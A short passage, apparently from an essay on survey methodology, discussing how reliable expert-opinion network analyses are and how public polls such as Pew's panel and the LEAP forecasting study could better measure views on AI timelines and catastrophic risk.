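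The details of these groups are unreliable. When Rafe and Das resampled the data to match the population better, on average only 23% of the links found in either the original or the resampled data appeared in both. Still, a hundred experts would be too small a sample to attempt this kind of analysis.

A survey of the public could help predict whether news of faster progress will increase support for regulation, but it would reveal little about how AI researchers reason, since they may have spent years thinking about both questions. Researchers could use LEAP to compare the two groups directly, because its public group and its experts already answer many of the same questions.

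Pew could make its panel much more useful by adding one question about timelines and one about catastrophe to at least three surveys. Analysts could then look separately at people who said in the first survey that they had heard a lot about AI. In June 2025, 47% of respondents, or about 2,400 people, said this. Many of them will have heard more about chatbots than about extinction, so it would help to ask directly whether they had ever thought about the risk.
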